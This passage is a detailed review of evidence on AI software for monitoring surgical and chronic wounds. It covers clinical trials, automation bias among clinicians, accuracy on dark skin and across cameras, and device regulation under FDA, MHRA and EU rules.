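These figures are much better than the 89% and 57% from the model's earlier test on stored photographs. The new rule about stitches probably explains part of the improvement, and the way the trial judged the software may explain another part. The clinicians who decided whether a photograph deserved priority were working with the software's flags, so a flag could have influenced the judgement that was later treated as correct. They overruled the software 44 times, so they weren't simply accepting its answers. But if a flag, or the lack of one, led a clinician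 to the wrong answer, that photograph appears in the table as a success.

The reference standard was also a reading of the photograph, not an examination of the patient. Seven patients in the Isla group had a confirmed infection, and the software failed to flag one of them. If it flagged the other six, it caught 86% of infections, with a 95% confidence interval from 49% to 97%. That figure may overstate the software's accuracy, because patients sent about six photographs each and the software flagged 44% of photographs. If flags had fallen at random, 97% of patients would have had at least one. Real flags tend to cluster on the same wounds, so the true share was lower, but a patient-level count is still an easy test for software that flags this often.

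### Waiting times, help and outcomes in WISDOM

A priority flag is useful only if clinicians respond sooner. They responded to 116 of the 154 flagged photographs (75%) within 24 hours, compared with 70% of everything patients sent. If both percentages count photographs, the figure for unflagged photographs was about 66%. The flag therefore saved little time, and one in four flagged photographs had no response within 24 hours. The trial didn't test the same platform with the flags switched off, so it can't establish whether the software made any difference to the wait.

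The trial also did not show that the software saves work. Seven staff members answered a survey and reported spending a median of two hours a week on digital monitoring and related study tasks, although one reported 22 hours.

Almost all patients (95%) sent at least one photograph, and clinicians could use 98% of the photographs. But 59% of survey respondents needed help taking the photographs, and 66% needed help sending them. This is a practical problem for anyone who lives alone with a wound on the chest or leg. The need for help also complicates the comparison of the two groups, because by chance far fewer people in the Isla group lived alone.

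| | Isla plus usual care | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Lived alone at the start | 4 of 62 (6%) | 14 of 58 (24%) |
| Infection within 30 days | 7 of 61 (11.5%) | 9 of 55 (16.4%) |
| Healed without complications at 30 days | 48 of 59 (81%) | 38 of 52 (73%) |
| Unplanned visit about the wound | 47% | 60% |
| Antibiotics for the wound | 19% | 28% |

All four outcomes favour Isla, but the numbers are too small to establish a benefit. The infection rate was 4.9 percentage points lower with Isla, with a 95% confidence interval from about 18 points lower to 8 points higher. Tanner and colleagues chose the sample size to estimate recruitment and drop-out rates, and expected only four or five infections per group. It is also hard to see how software designed to find infections would prevent them. If anything, closer monitoring should increase the number that doctors record.

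The trial couldn't measure how soon a doctor diagnosed an infection, the outcome most relevant to triage, because patients didn't reliably remember the date. Even a clear benefit would have been hard to attribute to the AI, because the Isla group got regular photo requests, a questionnaire and a specialist's review as well as the software, and the other group got none of these.

Reported harms were similar in the two groups (46 adverse events with Isla and 48 without). Care cost more in the Isla group, mainly because of one long readmission.

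The National Institute for Health and Care Research funded the trial with public money. One author, James Jurkiewicz, co-founded Isla Care, which sells the platform. Two others, including the lead author, work for an NHS trust that has a collaborative agreement with the company. These ties are a good reason for an independent team to run the larger trial, though they don't make the counts wrong.

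### Remote follow-up without image-reading AI

McLean, Mountain and colleagues (2021), in *Remote diagnosis of surgical-site infection using a mobile digital intervention*, randomised 492 patients after emergency abdominal surgery. In one group, 223 patients could report symptoms and send photographs by phone, and received reminders on days 3, 7 and 15. The other 269 patients had routine care. A simple rule-based program sorted the symptoms, and one senior clinician reviewed every response. No software analysed the photographs during the trial, although McLean and colleagues later used them as the older Edinburgh dataset for their machine-learning model.

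The trial mainly tested whether phone follow-up leads to earlier diagnosis. Doctors diagnosed infections after an average of 9.3 days in the phone group and 11.8 days in the other, a difference of 2.5 days that could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval from 6.6 days earlier to 1.6 days later). The trial had far less power than intended because the team had assumed a standard deviation of 1 day for the time to diagnosis, and the actual figure was more than 6 days.

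McLean and colleagues also report that the phone group had 3.7 times the odds of diagnosis within a week. This figure compares 14 of the 21 infected patients in the phone group with 7 of the 20 in the other group, and leaves out everyone without an infection. Among all randomised patients, the odds ratio is about 2.5. The team also chose this comparison after seeing the data, so the result is more a reason to run another trial than evidence to rely on.

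Patients followed up by phone were less likely to see a community service about their wound (11%, compared with 18% of the other group) and were happier with their access to advice, even though a third of them never used the tool. Their infections were no more or less severe. Phone follow-up could therefore reduce visits in a trial like WISDOM even if the software had no effect.

The trial also shows what photographs can cost. Seven patients had used the tool within 48 hours before a doctor diagnosed their infection.

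| What the clinician assessed | Infections caught (of 7) | False alarms | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | 7 | 51 | 84.4% |
| Photograph | 4 | 13 | 95.2% |
| Overall impression from both | 4 | 21 | 93.6% |

Macefield and colleagues cited this trial for the gain in specificity from adding images, but adding them also lowered sensitivity from 100% to 57%. Going by overall impression, the clinician avoided 30 false alarms but classed three infected patients as low-risk, apparently because their wounds looked fine. Seven infections are too few for a precise estimate. Still, a service could reasonably use a photograph to raise the level of concern, but never to cancel an alarm based on symptoms.

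A follow-on study of 200 patients, *Evaluation of remote digital postoperative wound monitoring in routine surgical practice* (McLean, Sgrò and colleagues, 2023), had no control group. Among the patients who developed infections, the average time to diagnosis was 10.0 days for those who used the tool and 15.4 days for those who didn't. However, only eight of the infected patients were non-users, and people who ignore reminders may also be slower to see a doctor.

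### A Spanish app that answers the patient directly

In the British studies, a clinician acted as an intermediary between the software and the patient. Craus-Miguel, Munar and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Surgical Wound Monitoring*, tested their own Android app, RedScar, which tells patients directly whether they need a check-up. The patient answers questions about symptoms such as pain, heat, swelling, discharge and fever, then photographs the wound. The software measures the proportion of reddish pixels and combines it with the answers.

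The study included 47 patients who had abdominal surgery in the Balearic Islands. They used the app on days 3 and 10, and on the same days a doctor or nurse examined them without knowing the app's result. The study has a better reference standard than WISDOM because clinicians examined every patient who attended, including those the app had cleared.

Five patients developed an infection, and the app detected all five. With so few infections, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 57% to 100%. The app also raised 14 false alarms among 83 photographs of uninfected wounds, a specificity of 83%, so about one alarm in four was correct. The paper's discussion gives 16 false alarms, which would make the specificity 81%. The team calculated the best cut-off for redness, 63% of pixels, from the study's own images. If the reported accuracy depends on that cut-off, accuracy will probably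 be lower in new patients.

Every patient had appointments for examination, regardless of the app's results. Craus-Miguel and colleagues call the app safe because they detected no complications from remote follow-up, but these appointments would have caught any infection the app had missed. A study without them would properly test the app's safety but would be much riskier.

In a survey of 42 patients, 31% had consulted a health professional because of the app's result, and 36% had also looked for information elsewhere, for example on the web or from relatives. Some patients clearly didn't treat the app's answer as final. The app had frozen during upload or analysis for 43% of them, which probably reduced their confidence in it. Some photographs also showed dressings or coloured disinfectant, and the disinfectant can distort a measurement of redness.

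### German and Korean apps for nurses

Pinnekamp and colleagues put the network by Brehmer and colleagues, which distinguishes pressure injuries from incontinence-associated dermatitis, into an app for nurses at a Munich hospital. They observed 45 wound care sessions without the app and, in a later period, 43 with it. The app showed a wound type only if the network's confidence was at least 80%, and a category only if it was at least 60%. Nurses had to check and confirm every entry. The reference standard was a bedside assessment of each wound by a member of the study team.

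| | Without the app | With the app |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for care and records | 9.2 minutes | 12.8 minutes |
| Task load reported by nurses (0 to 100) | 48.8 | 46.9 |
| Nurse pressed red skin to test it, or had no need to | 62% | 88% |
| Nurse named the wound type correctly | 91% (41 of 45) | 88% (38 of 43) |
| Nurse also chose the right category | 32% (13 of 41) | 66% (25 of 38) |
| Pressure relief in place, or not needed | 67% | 77% |

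The app added 3.65 minutes per care session (95% confidence interval 1.41 to 5.89) and didn't noticeably change the task load. Nurses were new to the app, so the delay might shrink with practice. Their records may also have been more complete.

The improvement in categories is odd because the network predicted them poorly. On the ward, its overall F1 was 55% for pressure injury categories and 29% for dermatitis categories. It was much better at wound type, with an average F1 of about 82% for the two conditions (down from 93% on stored photographs), but nurses with the app were no better at naming the type. They were already right nine times out of ten, so they had little room to improve. Pinnekamp and colleagues suspect that the app's written guidance on categories helped more than the predictions did. Similarly, more nurses may have pressed the skin because the app prompted them to record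 the result. A paper checklist with the same guidance and prompts might have worked about as well.

The two periods were months apart and the study didn't randomise nurses, so changes in staff or patients could also explain some of the differences. In a regression analysis, use of the app didn't predict overall adherence to guidelines. The study didn't track healing. The increase in pressure relief, the change most likely to matter to patients, was small enough to be due to chance.

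In the smaller Korean pilot, ten intensive care nurses in Daejeon used a staging app for two weeks (Jang, Ihm and colleagues, 2026, *Clinical Validation of Object Detection Models for AI-Based Pressure Injury Stage Classification*). The nurses assessed 46 pressure injuries, recording their own stage for each before they saw the app's. One wound specialist then staged the photographs without seeing either answer. The app's stage matched the specialist's in 40 cases (87%, 95% confidence interval 74% to 95%).

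Jang and colleagues report no "critical" errors, but they count an error as critical only if the app understates the injury by two or more stages. Calling a Stage 3 injury Stage 2 doesn't count as critical, although it could delay treatment. The app also has no category for deep tissue or unstageable injuries.

The nurses estimated, partly from memory, that assessment and documentation took about one minute with the app instead of four to six, but nobody timed them. The German observers did time nurses and found that the work took longer with an app, though it was a different app that asked for more information. The nurses also said that the app helped them tell Stage 2 from Stage 3. The pilot didn't measure their accuracy after they had seen the app's answer, so it is unknown whether the app made their staging more accurate.

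### Automation bias

A clinician was supposed to catch the software's mistakes in all these pilots except the Spanish one. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer over one's own judgement or other evidence, weakens this safeguard.

The most direct evidence from wound care is a simulation by Kücking, Hübner and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support* (2024). They asked 210 German nurses and physicians whether photographs of chronic wounds showed maceration, which is skin at the wound edge softened by moisture. The participants judged six photographs alone, then six with an AI recommendation. Three of the six recommendations were wrong, and nobody had warned the participants that this could happen. Those without certified wound care training agreed with 46% of the wrong recommendations, and those with it agreed with 29%. (An answer of "not sure" counted as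 half an agreement.)

Some participants who agreed with wrong advice in the simulation would have made the same mistake unaided, so automation bias does not explain all of the agreement. In *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence* (Kücking, Hübner and Busch, 2025), 481 health professionals got 79% of such photographs right without help, an error rate of about 21%. Participants in the simulation agreed with wrong advice about 39% of the time on average, so perhaps half of that agreement was error that would have happened anyway. This estimate is rough because the photographs were different, and those with wrong advice may have been harder.

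*Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making* (Kücking, Busch and colleagues, 2026) reports that the odds of a correct decision were ten times as high when the AI's advice was right as when it was wrong. It appears to analyse almost the same participants as the earlier study, so it isn't independent confirmation. Physicians resisted wrong advice better than nurses in the earlier analysis, but in this one, profession had no significant effect on accuracy. Training in wound care helped in both analyses.

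In most experiments with other medical images, wrong advice made readers less accurate, but the size of the effect varied enormously. The best-known example is a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review, describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

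At the other end is a trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), in which eight pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with AI help. Only 12 diagnoses (0.2%) changed from right to wrong to match an AI error. But the AI was wrong only 120 times, and in 81 of those cases the pathologist had already given the same wrong answer unaided. The AI's errors could therefore have changed at most 39 correct diagnoses, and they changed 12, or nearly a third. The overall rate was low because the pathologists received very little bad advice, not because they were especially resistant to it. A wound tool that misses one infection in seven would give its users bad advice much more often.

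In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts assessing tumour samples changed their answer across a clinical threshold to follow the AI 67 times in 560 assessments. These changes corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38. Time pressure didn't make the harmful changes more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

Whether following a tool does more good than harm depends on which of the two is more accurate. Let c be a clinician's sensitivity for infection and s the tool's. If the clinician gives way in a share r of disagreements, in either direction, then

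sensitivity with the tool = c + r × (s − c)

Deferring to the tool therefore helps if it is more sensitive than the clinician, and harms if it is less sensitive. But clinicians may accept an all-clear more readily than a flag, because an all-clear saves them work. In the Edinburgh data from the previous section, clinicians caught eight infections that the model missed, and the model caught nine that they missed. If the clinicians had accepted half of those wrong all-clears but only a quarter of the correct flags, they would have missed four infections that they had caught and found only about two that they had missed, even though the model was very slightly more sensitive than they were.

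Warnings alone may not prevent this. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong AI advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. The problem may also occur with human advice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Bad advice reduced accuracy whichever label it carried.

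Hiding uncertain answers, as the Munich app does, is a more promising remedy. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that withholding some predictions made bad advice less harmful overall but led to more false negatives.

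## Tests by skin tone, camera and image quality

Having a clinician check the software's answers is a weak safeguard if the same sign is difficult for both to detect. This is most likely with redness on dark skin and with photographs that are dim, off-colour or blurred. If such photographs make up only a small share of a test, the average result can be good even when results on them are poor.

### Redness on dark skin

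Inflamed skin looks red because its small blood vessels widen, and blood absorbs green and blue light more than red. Melanin, the skin's pigment, lies above those vessels and absorbs some of the light on its way in and on its way out. If melanin lets through a share t of the green light each way, it multiplies the difference in green light between inflamed and normal skin by t². With invented values for t of 0.8 for light skin and 0.4 for dark skin, the results are 0.64 and 0.16, so the same inflammation makes a quarter as much difference in a photograph of dark skin. Shine on the skin and camera noise don't shrink along with that difference. Inflamed dark skin may look purple, grey or slightly darker than the skin around it, or no different at all.

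Wounds International's *Wound Care and Skin Tone* (2023) includes a photograph of inflamed skin with no visible redness. The clinician recognised the inflammation because the area was warm, slightly swollen and painful to touch. The cause was thrombophlebitis (an inflamed vein with a clot), but an infected wound could also show no visible redness in a photograph.

Stage 1 pressure injuries are especially easy to miss on dark skin, because the main sign is redness that doesn't turn pale when pressed. Healthy dark skin may not visibly turn pale either, so the test is less useful, and warmth, firmness and pain matter more. According to Wounds UK's *Addressing skin tone bias in wound care*, patients with dark skin are more likely to have their pressure injuries diagnosed at a higher stage, because staff miss the early signs.

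Software can inherit the problem if the people who labelled its training and test photographs also overlooked redness on dark skin.

### Three ways to measure skin tone

Researchers can't compare accuracy across skin tones without knowing each patient's skin tone, and photograph collections rarely record it. Kalb, Kushibar and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Skin Tone Fairness in Dermatological Lesion Classification*, describe the same gap in public collections of skin disease photographs. Other teams had estimated skin tone from the pictures instead.

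The best-known scale, the Fitzpatrick scale, classifies skin by how easily it burns or tans in ultraviolet light, from type I (lightest) to type VI (darkest). Two people of the same type can differ in colour, and anyone who assigns a type from a photograph is guessing. The WISDOM team avoided the scale for this reason.

The second method calculates an angle from the colour of the skin in the picture, called the individual typology angle (ITA):

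ITA = arctan((L − 50) / b) × 180 / π

Here L is lightness from 0 to 100 and b measures how yellow or blue the colour is. In the development study of the Isla model, Rochon and colleagues describe angles above 55° as typical of light skin and angles below 28° as dark. Calculating the angle for thousands of pictures takes little computing power, but lighting easily distorts the result. Skin with L = 65 and b = 15 has an angle of 45°. If a dimmer room lowers L to 57 with b unchanged, the angle falls to 25° and the same skin is classed as dark.

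Redness also distorts the angle. *Beyond Fitzpatrick*, which automated the measurement for dermatology patients, excluded people with widespread redness because their readings could be wrong. This is a problem for wound research because the visible skin is often inflamed. Rochon and colleagues had a specialist nurse review the computed skin-tone classes and correct them where necessary, but the nurse also had only the photograph. Rochon and colleagues recommend that future studies assess skin tone face to face.

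The WISDOM trial used the third method, matching the patient's skin to a six-band colour bar. The match is independent of the wound photograph, but it still depends on the light in the room, the part of the body and the judgement of the person making it.

A colorimeter, an instrument that measures skin colour under its own light, avoids some of these faults. *Colorimeter-Supervised Skin Tone Estimation from Dermatoscopic Images for Fairness Auditing* (2026) trained networks to predict colorimeter readings from pictures taken through a dermatoscope, a lighted magnifier for examining skin. The networks did much better than methods that pick out representative pixels. The result may not hold for wound photographs taken with phones, because their lighting is far less consistent.

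Skin tone may also be the wrong way to group test photographs. Paxton and Kapo (2026) studied software that outlines skin lesions and found larger errors where the lesion contrasted little with the surrounding skin. Measures of how pigment varied across the image were more informative than skin-tone categories. A pale wound on pale skin could cause similar errors, and a test that only compares light skin with dark skin would miss them.

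### The Isla model on light and dark skin

Rochon and colleagues tested the Isla model on 2,592 photographs of light skin and 1,042 of dark skin, using specialist nurses' readings as the reference standard.

| What the nurses saw | Light-skin photographs | Dark-skin photographs | Sensitivity, light | Sensitivity, dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discolouration | 195 | 31 | 64% | 48% |
| Gap in the incision | 47 | 21 | 70% | 48% |
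| Unexpected fluid or tissue | 154 | 47 | 73% | 70% |
| Stitches or clips | 682 | 166 | 86% | 80% |
| Any of the four (priority) | 908 | 228 | 89% | 88% |

The two largest gaps are based on few cases. For discolouration, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 3 points in favour of dark skin to 35 points against it, and for gaps in the incision, from 2 points in favour to 48 against. Either difference could be due to chance, but both estimates are worse for dark skin, and the difference for discolouration has a plausible physical cause. Rochon and colleagues also blame the training data, of which 36% showed dark skin, and say that wound features on dark skin had produced many conflicting labels.

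The nearly equal sensitivity for priority pictures is only limited evidence that the model detects discolouration equally well in both groups. About three-quarters of the priority pictures in each group showed stitches or clips, so the model could flag most of them without detecting any discolouration.

The nurses may have missed discolouration too. They noted it in 7.5% of the light-skin photographs but only 3.0% of the dark-skin ones. If the true rate was 7.5% in both groups, about 78 dark-skin photographs would have shown discolouration, and the nurses would have missed 47 of them. The model reported discolouration in 14% of the dark-skin photographs where the nurses saw none. At that rate, it would have detected about seven of the 47, and its true sensitivity would be 28% instead of 48%.

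That is probably too pessimistic. The nurses also noted stitches or clips, which are harder to overlook than redness, less often on dark skin (16% of photographs, compared with 26%). The two groups may have had different operations or sent their pictures at different times. If so, some of the difference in discolouration is real.

The WISDOM trial seems to contradict these results. *AI-enabled digital wound monitoring after cardiac surgery* reports that the model agreed with clinicians on 105 of 110 photographs of darker skin (95%) and 200 of 239 photographs of light skin (84%). It concludes that the model did slightly better on darker skin.

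But agreement and sensitivity are different measures, because agreement also counts routine pictures that the model correctly leaves unflagged. The development study's figures imply an overall agreement of about 66% on light skin and 69% on dark skin. By the trial's measure, the model therefore also did better on dark skin in the development study, even though it found less of the discolouration there. Its specificity was higher on dark skin (64%, compared with 54%), and a larger share of the dark-skin pictures were routine.

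The trial doesn't report misses and false alarms separately for each skin tone. The model made five misses and 39 false alarms in total. Five of these 44 errors were among the 110 photographs of darker skin, which gives an agreement of 95%. If all five were misses and 22 of the 110 photographs deserved priority, sensitivity would be 77% on darker skin and 100% on light skin. If none of the five was a miss, sensitivity would be higher on darker skin.

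The two studies also defined light and dark skin very differently. The development study counted the five lightest of eight classes as "light", while the trial counted only the lightest of six bands as "light" and the other five as "dark". Many people with light brown skin would count as light in the first study and dark in the second. Of the 62 patients in the trial's AI group, 22 counted as "dark", but only two of the 62 were Black, while 18 were Asian. The 110 photographs came from at most 22 people, so they carry less information than 110 independent cases.

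The results are therefore compatible, and the trial provides almost no evidence about very dark skin. The development figures are more worrying and, although they are weak evidence, they remain the better guide for discolouration.

### Training on light skin and testing on dark skin

Cassidy, McBride and colleagues (2025), in *An enhanced harmonic densely connected hybrid transformer network architecture*, ran a more direct experiment, led from Manchester Metropolitan University. They trained networks on 4,717 photographs of wounds on light skin and tested them on 342 photographs of wounds on darker skin. The task was segmentation, which means marking the pixels that belong to the wound. The score was the Dice coefficient:

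Dice = 2 × (pixels marked by both network and expert) / (pixels marked by network + pixels marked by expert)

This is the F1 score calculated over pixels, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no overlap. Validation used another 1,180 photographs of light skin.

| Version (each adds to the one before) | Light skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|
| Existing network | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Extra brightness channel and changed layers | 0.71 | 0.68 |
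| Earlier training on computer-generated wounds | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| 363 photographs of meat added to the training set | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Training in five rounds on different splits | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Flipped copies of each test photograph | 0.78 | 0.76 |

The existing network lost 8 points on dark skin, and the final version lost 2. The final version still missed 25% of the wound pixels on dark skin, down from 33%. The brightness channel exaggerates the contrast between light and dark areas, and together with the changed layers it improved results on dark skin but not on light skin. The meat was included because its texture resembles that of a wound.

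The improvement is probably smaller than it looks. Cassidy and colleagues chose the brightness-channel strength that scored best on the dark-skin test photographs, so the test was no longer independent. A weaker setting had scored better on the light-skin photographs. Test data also probably leaked into training, because one of the two programs that generated the artificial wounds had been trained on an entire public collection that supplied 68 of the 342 test photographs. The light-skin score in the last row is identical to the one above it and seems not to include the flipped copies. Without those copies, the remaining gap is 3 points.

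Other faults make the dark-skin scores too low. In 14 of the test photographs, the expert outline was blank although a wound was clearly visible, so a network that marked the wound correctly got no credit. If each of these scored zero and the published figure is an average over photographs, removing them would raise the final score from 0.76 to about 0.79. Cassidy and colleagues don't report a similar check of the light-skin photographs. The two sets also came from the source collections in different proportions, so they differed in more than skin tone.

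Expert outlines are a rough standard. When two specialists outlined the same 800 foot ulcers, their Dice score against each other was 0.70. Two clinicians judged that even the existing network, which was trained only on light skin, usually found the wound in the dark-skin test set. On a scale of 0 to 5 stars, they gave at least 4 to about 93% of its outlines and about 96% of the final version's.

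That result is encouraging for measuring a wound's area but much less relevant to detecting infection. An open wound bed stands out on skin of any colour, whereas spreading redness appears in the skin around the wound. The experiment did not test whether the networks could detect redness.

Cassidy and colleagues could find only 342 public photographs of wounds on darker skin with expert outlines, compared with 5,897 on light skin. They add that most public collections of chronic wounds came from patients with lighter skin, and that the collections with some darker skin don't include figures for how much. For burns, the 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Bias in Burn Care* found almost no imaging studies that gave separate results for patients with darker skin.

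### Cameras and lighting

A network can come to depend on the colours and sharpness that particular cameras gave its training photographs. According to the 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence in Burn and Wound Care*, systems that judge burn depth often have sensitivities and specificities above 85%, but frequently do worse on photographs taken with other cameras, in other lighting or of other patients. The largest measured drop for wounds was from 85% to at most 30%, in the Yunnan staging test, but it can't be attributed to cameras alone because the annotators and the mix of stages also differed.

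*DermAI* (2026), which describes a phone app for photographing skin lesions, reports a similar problem. Models trained on public collections failed on the app's photographs but improved after further training on local ones. The same approach might partly help with wounds, but a clinic would need its own labelled photographs and would have to set some aside for testing.

Rochon and colleagues trained the Isla model on pictures from many devices and in varied lighting so that it would cope with whatever patients sent, but they don't report results by phone or by lighting. To isolate the camera's effect, a nurse could photograph the same wound with several phones within a minute or two, and the team could count how often the software's answer changed. *WILLIE* (October 2026), which uses public image collections to benchmark wound software, lists images from more devices, institutions and care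 settings as a priority for future work.

Bad lighting may harm software more than slight blur does. McLean and colleagues' network, for example, shrinks each photograph to 256 by 256 pixels. When it shrinks a 12-megapixel picture, each new pixel averages a block of roughly 12 by 16 original ones, so a blur only a few pixels wide largely disappears. A yellow cast from a lamp or a shadow across the wound remains. Blur matters more for a small wound in a large picture, particularly if the software crops the picture to the wound before shrinking it.

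Blur and poor light probably lower the software's sensitivity, but this is an inference from how it works. A team could easily test it by blurring or darkening a stored set of test photographs by known amounts and recording the loss of sensitivity at each step. Neither Isla study does this or reports accuracy separately for blurred or dim pictures.

### Quality checks and colour charts

Many tests leave out bad photographs, as the Isla development study did. *AI‐Based Wound Measurement in a Telemedicine‐Style Workflow* used only 20 of 40 wound photographs taken by a standard protocol at a university hospital. Reasons for exclusion included dressings, debris, a missing scale and wounds only partly in view, as well as the lack of a matching measurement. Patients at home have no such protocol, so software that works on these selected hospital photographs could do considerably worse on theirs.

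Patients in the WISDOM trial did better, and clinicians could use all but eight of their 357 photographs. Three of the eight were blurred, and the other five came from three patients. Two of these patients had left the dressing on, and the third had photographed a hospital printout showing the wound on the day of discharge.

An automatic quality check could prompt the patient to retake a picture while still holding the phone. DermAI runs such checks on the phone, but the improvement it reports came from local training, so it doesn't show how much the checks contributed. A check for sharpness and brightness would probably have caught the three blurred photographs in WISDOM. But it could easily have passed the pictures of the dressings and the printout, which may be sharp and well lit. The printout is the most dangerous of these because it shows a real wound as it looked days or weeks earlier,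 so software could confidently find no infection when the wound is now infected.

Quality checks can also introduce errors. A brightness rule tuned on light skin might reject more photographs of dark skin. Most of the WISDOM patients surveyed needed help to take their pictures, so some people would presumably give up after a second or third rejection. A service that counted only accepted photographs would then report better accuracy but leave some of its patients out of the figure. The burn-care review found that wound apps rarely report whether image quality differs between patient groups.

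A colour chart is a card with patches of known colour that the photographer places beside the wound. Software compares the patches in the picture with their true colours, works out the correction that best fits all of them, and applies it to the whole picture. This should remove most of the colour cast from a lamp or a phone's automatic colour settings. The wound measurement team included a 24-patch chart in its photographs but mentions colour calibration only as a future use, so its study does not measure the benefit.

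Calibration can't restore contrast lost to skin pigment or detail lost in deep shadow. Specialists missed much of the redness even with the controlled lighting of the Dutch glass-plate camera.

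## Legal requirements, product clearances and incident reports

Any legal duty to test wound software on people, including people with dark skin, before selling it depends on whether the law counts the software as a medical device. Regulators decide this mainly from the intended use, meaning the purpose and users that the manufacturer declares. An app sold for filing wound photographs could therefore be exempt from rules that apply to an app sold for finding infections, even if both run the same neural network.

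MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) is the UK device regulator's guidance on software that transcribes medical consultations. It states that a disclaimer such as "not for diagnosis" has no effect if the company makes or implies medical claims elsewhere, for example on its website or in a sales presentation. In one example, a plain note-taking product becomes a medical device only because its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". The same reasoning would presumably apply to a wound camera.

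### Image analysis under US law

US law exempts some software that helps clinicians make decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the Food and Drug Administration interprets the exemption. Software has to meet all four of these conditions:

- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or certain signals and patterns such as a heart trace.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms or test results.
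- It supports a health professional's decisions, without replacing or directing the professional's judgement.
- The professional can review the basis for each recommendation and so does not have to rely mainly on the software.

Software that reads wound photographs fails the condition about images, because FDA counts any picture that software analyses for a medical purpose as a medical image, even if it was taken for another reason. Offering several possible diagnoses instead of one doesn't change this, because FDA's examples of devices include software that ranks diagnoses by how an abnormality looks in an image. FDA's guidance isn't binding, but the four conditions are part of the statute.

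Measuring a wound also counts as analysing an image, so a tool that only calculates a wound's area is a device too. However, it may fall into a lower risk class than a tool that diagnoses. It may qualify for Class I, the lowest of three, and FDA doesn't review most Class I devices before they go on sale. FDA also chooses not to enforce its requirements for some low-risk software, so a product can legally be a device without FDA having reviewed it.

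A program that never receives the photograph might be exempt from regulation as a medical device. If a nurse typed in "pus, redness spreading 3 cm", the program could match those findings to a published guideline and show how it did so. But the exemption doesn't cover urgent decisions, and FDA treats a sepsis alarm as a device even if it uses only medical records. FDA reasons that people rely more on automated suggestions when they have no time to check them.

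### A burn device and a new US category

In May 2026, FDA authorised DeepView, a burn-imaging system from Spectral AI in Dallas. DeepView highlights areas of a burn that are unlikely to heal within 21 days without surgery or other major treatment. The company used the De Novo route, which is for devices that have no equivalent already on the market. FDA (2026) therefore created a new Class II category, for software that helps healthcare providers assess skin wounds without touching them. Makers of equivalent products can now use this category, but they have to meet the same special controls:

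- Users must characterise wounds more accurately with the device than without it, in the intended patients and under realistic conditions.
- The company must report the software's own sensitivity and specificity, justify them clinically, and explain how it established the true answers.
- It must analyse the results by relevant subgroup and put them on the label, with confidence intervals.
- It must show that the results are consistent across operators and in difficult conditions.

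Few of the studies in earlier sections would meet the requirement to compare users with and without the device. The UMass test of Infection-Reasoner measured the software alone. The Munich study compared nurses with and without an app, but those with the app were no better at naming the wound type.

The controls set no minimum sensitivity, so much depends on what FDA accepts as a clinical justification. FDA lists delayed treatment from false negatives as a risk of such devices. According to DeepView's indications, an image with no highlighted area means there is no deep burn tissue. A physician who sees such an image has no outlined area to question.

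It is unclear whether software that detects infection would fit the new category. The definition covers software that reports a wound's "classification, severity, or healing potential", which seems broad enough to include infection. But manufacturers may find it hard to argue that an infection tool is equivalent to a burn device, and FDA could require a separate De Novo request. The Spanish app RedScar would not fit, because it gives results directly to patients and the category covers only prescription use by healthcare providers.

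### Rule 11 and the EU AI Act

Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation classifies software by the harm that decisions based on it could cause. The classes below follow the wording quoted by the Johner Institute, a consultancy. The wound examples are illustrations, not official rulings.

| Worst effect of a decision based on the software | Class | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Less serious harm | IIa | A clean, shallow wound gets the wrong dressing |
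| Serious deterioration, or surgery | IIb | A moderate infection spreads and needs an operation |
| Death or irreversible deterioration | III | A severe infection goes untreated and the patient loses a leg |

From Class IIa upwards, an independent organisation called a notified body has to assess the product before sale. Under the rule's wording, a manufacturer can argue that no treatment decision rests on its software's output if clinicians review every photograph and the software only changes the order of review. It can't make this argument if the software clears patients without a clinician seeing their photographs, as in the Edinburgh simulation. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11*, a commentary on the official EU guidance, describes Class I as a small residual category for medical software.

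Rule 11 may change because the European Commission proposed revising the device rules in December 2025 (*Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro*, 2025). Lawyers disagree about how this would affect software. Baker McKenzie expects lower classes for some products, which would then need no notified body (*The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic*, 2025). According to Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation*, almost all medical software is expected to stay in Class IIa or above. The European Parliament's public health committee has backed most of the proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, but the present rule applies until Parliament and the member states adopt a final text.

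A device's class also matters under the AI Act, which generally treats a device as high-risk if it contains AI and needs a notified body's assessment. The manufacturer must then manage risks throughout the product's life, keep logs and technical records, and show that the system is accurate and robust. The training and test data must sufficiently represent the people on whom clinicians will use the device, which would be hard to show for a network trained almost entirely on light skin. The design must also let people oversee the system and stay aware of automation bias. Moving a wound tool down to Class I would therefore usually free its manufacturer from these duties and from the notified body's assessment.

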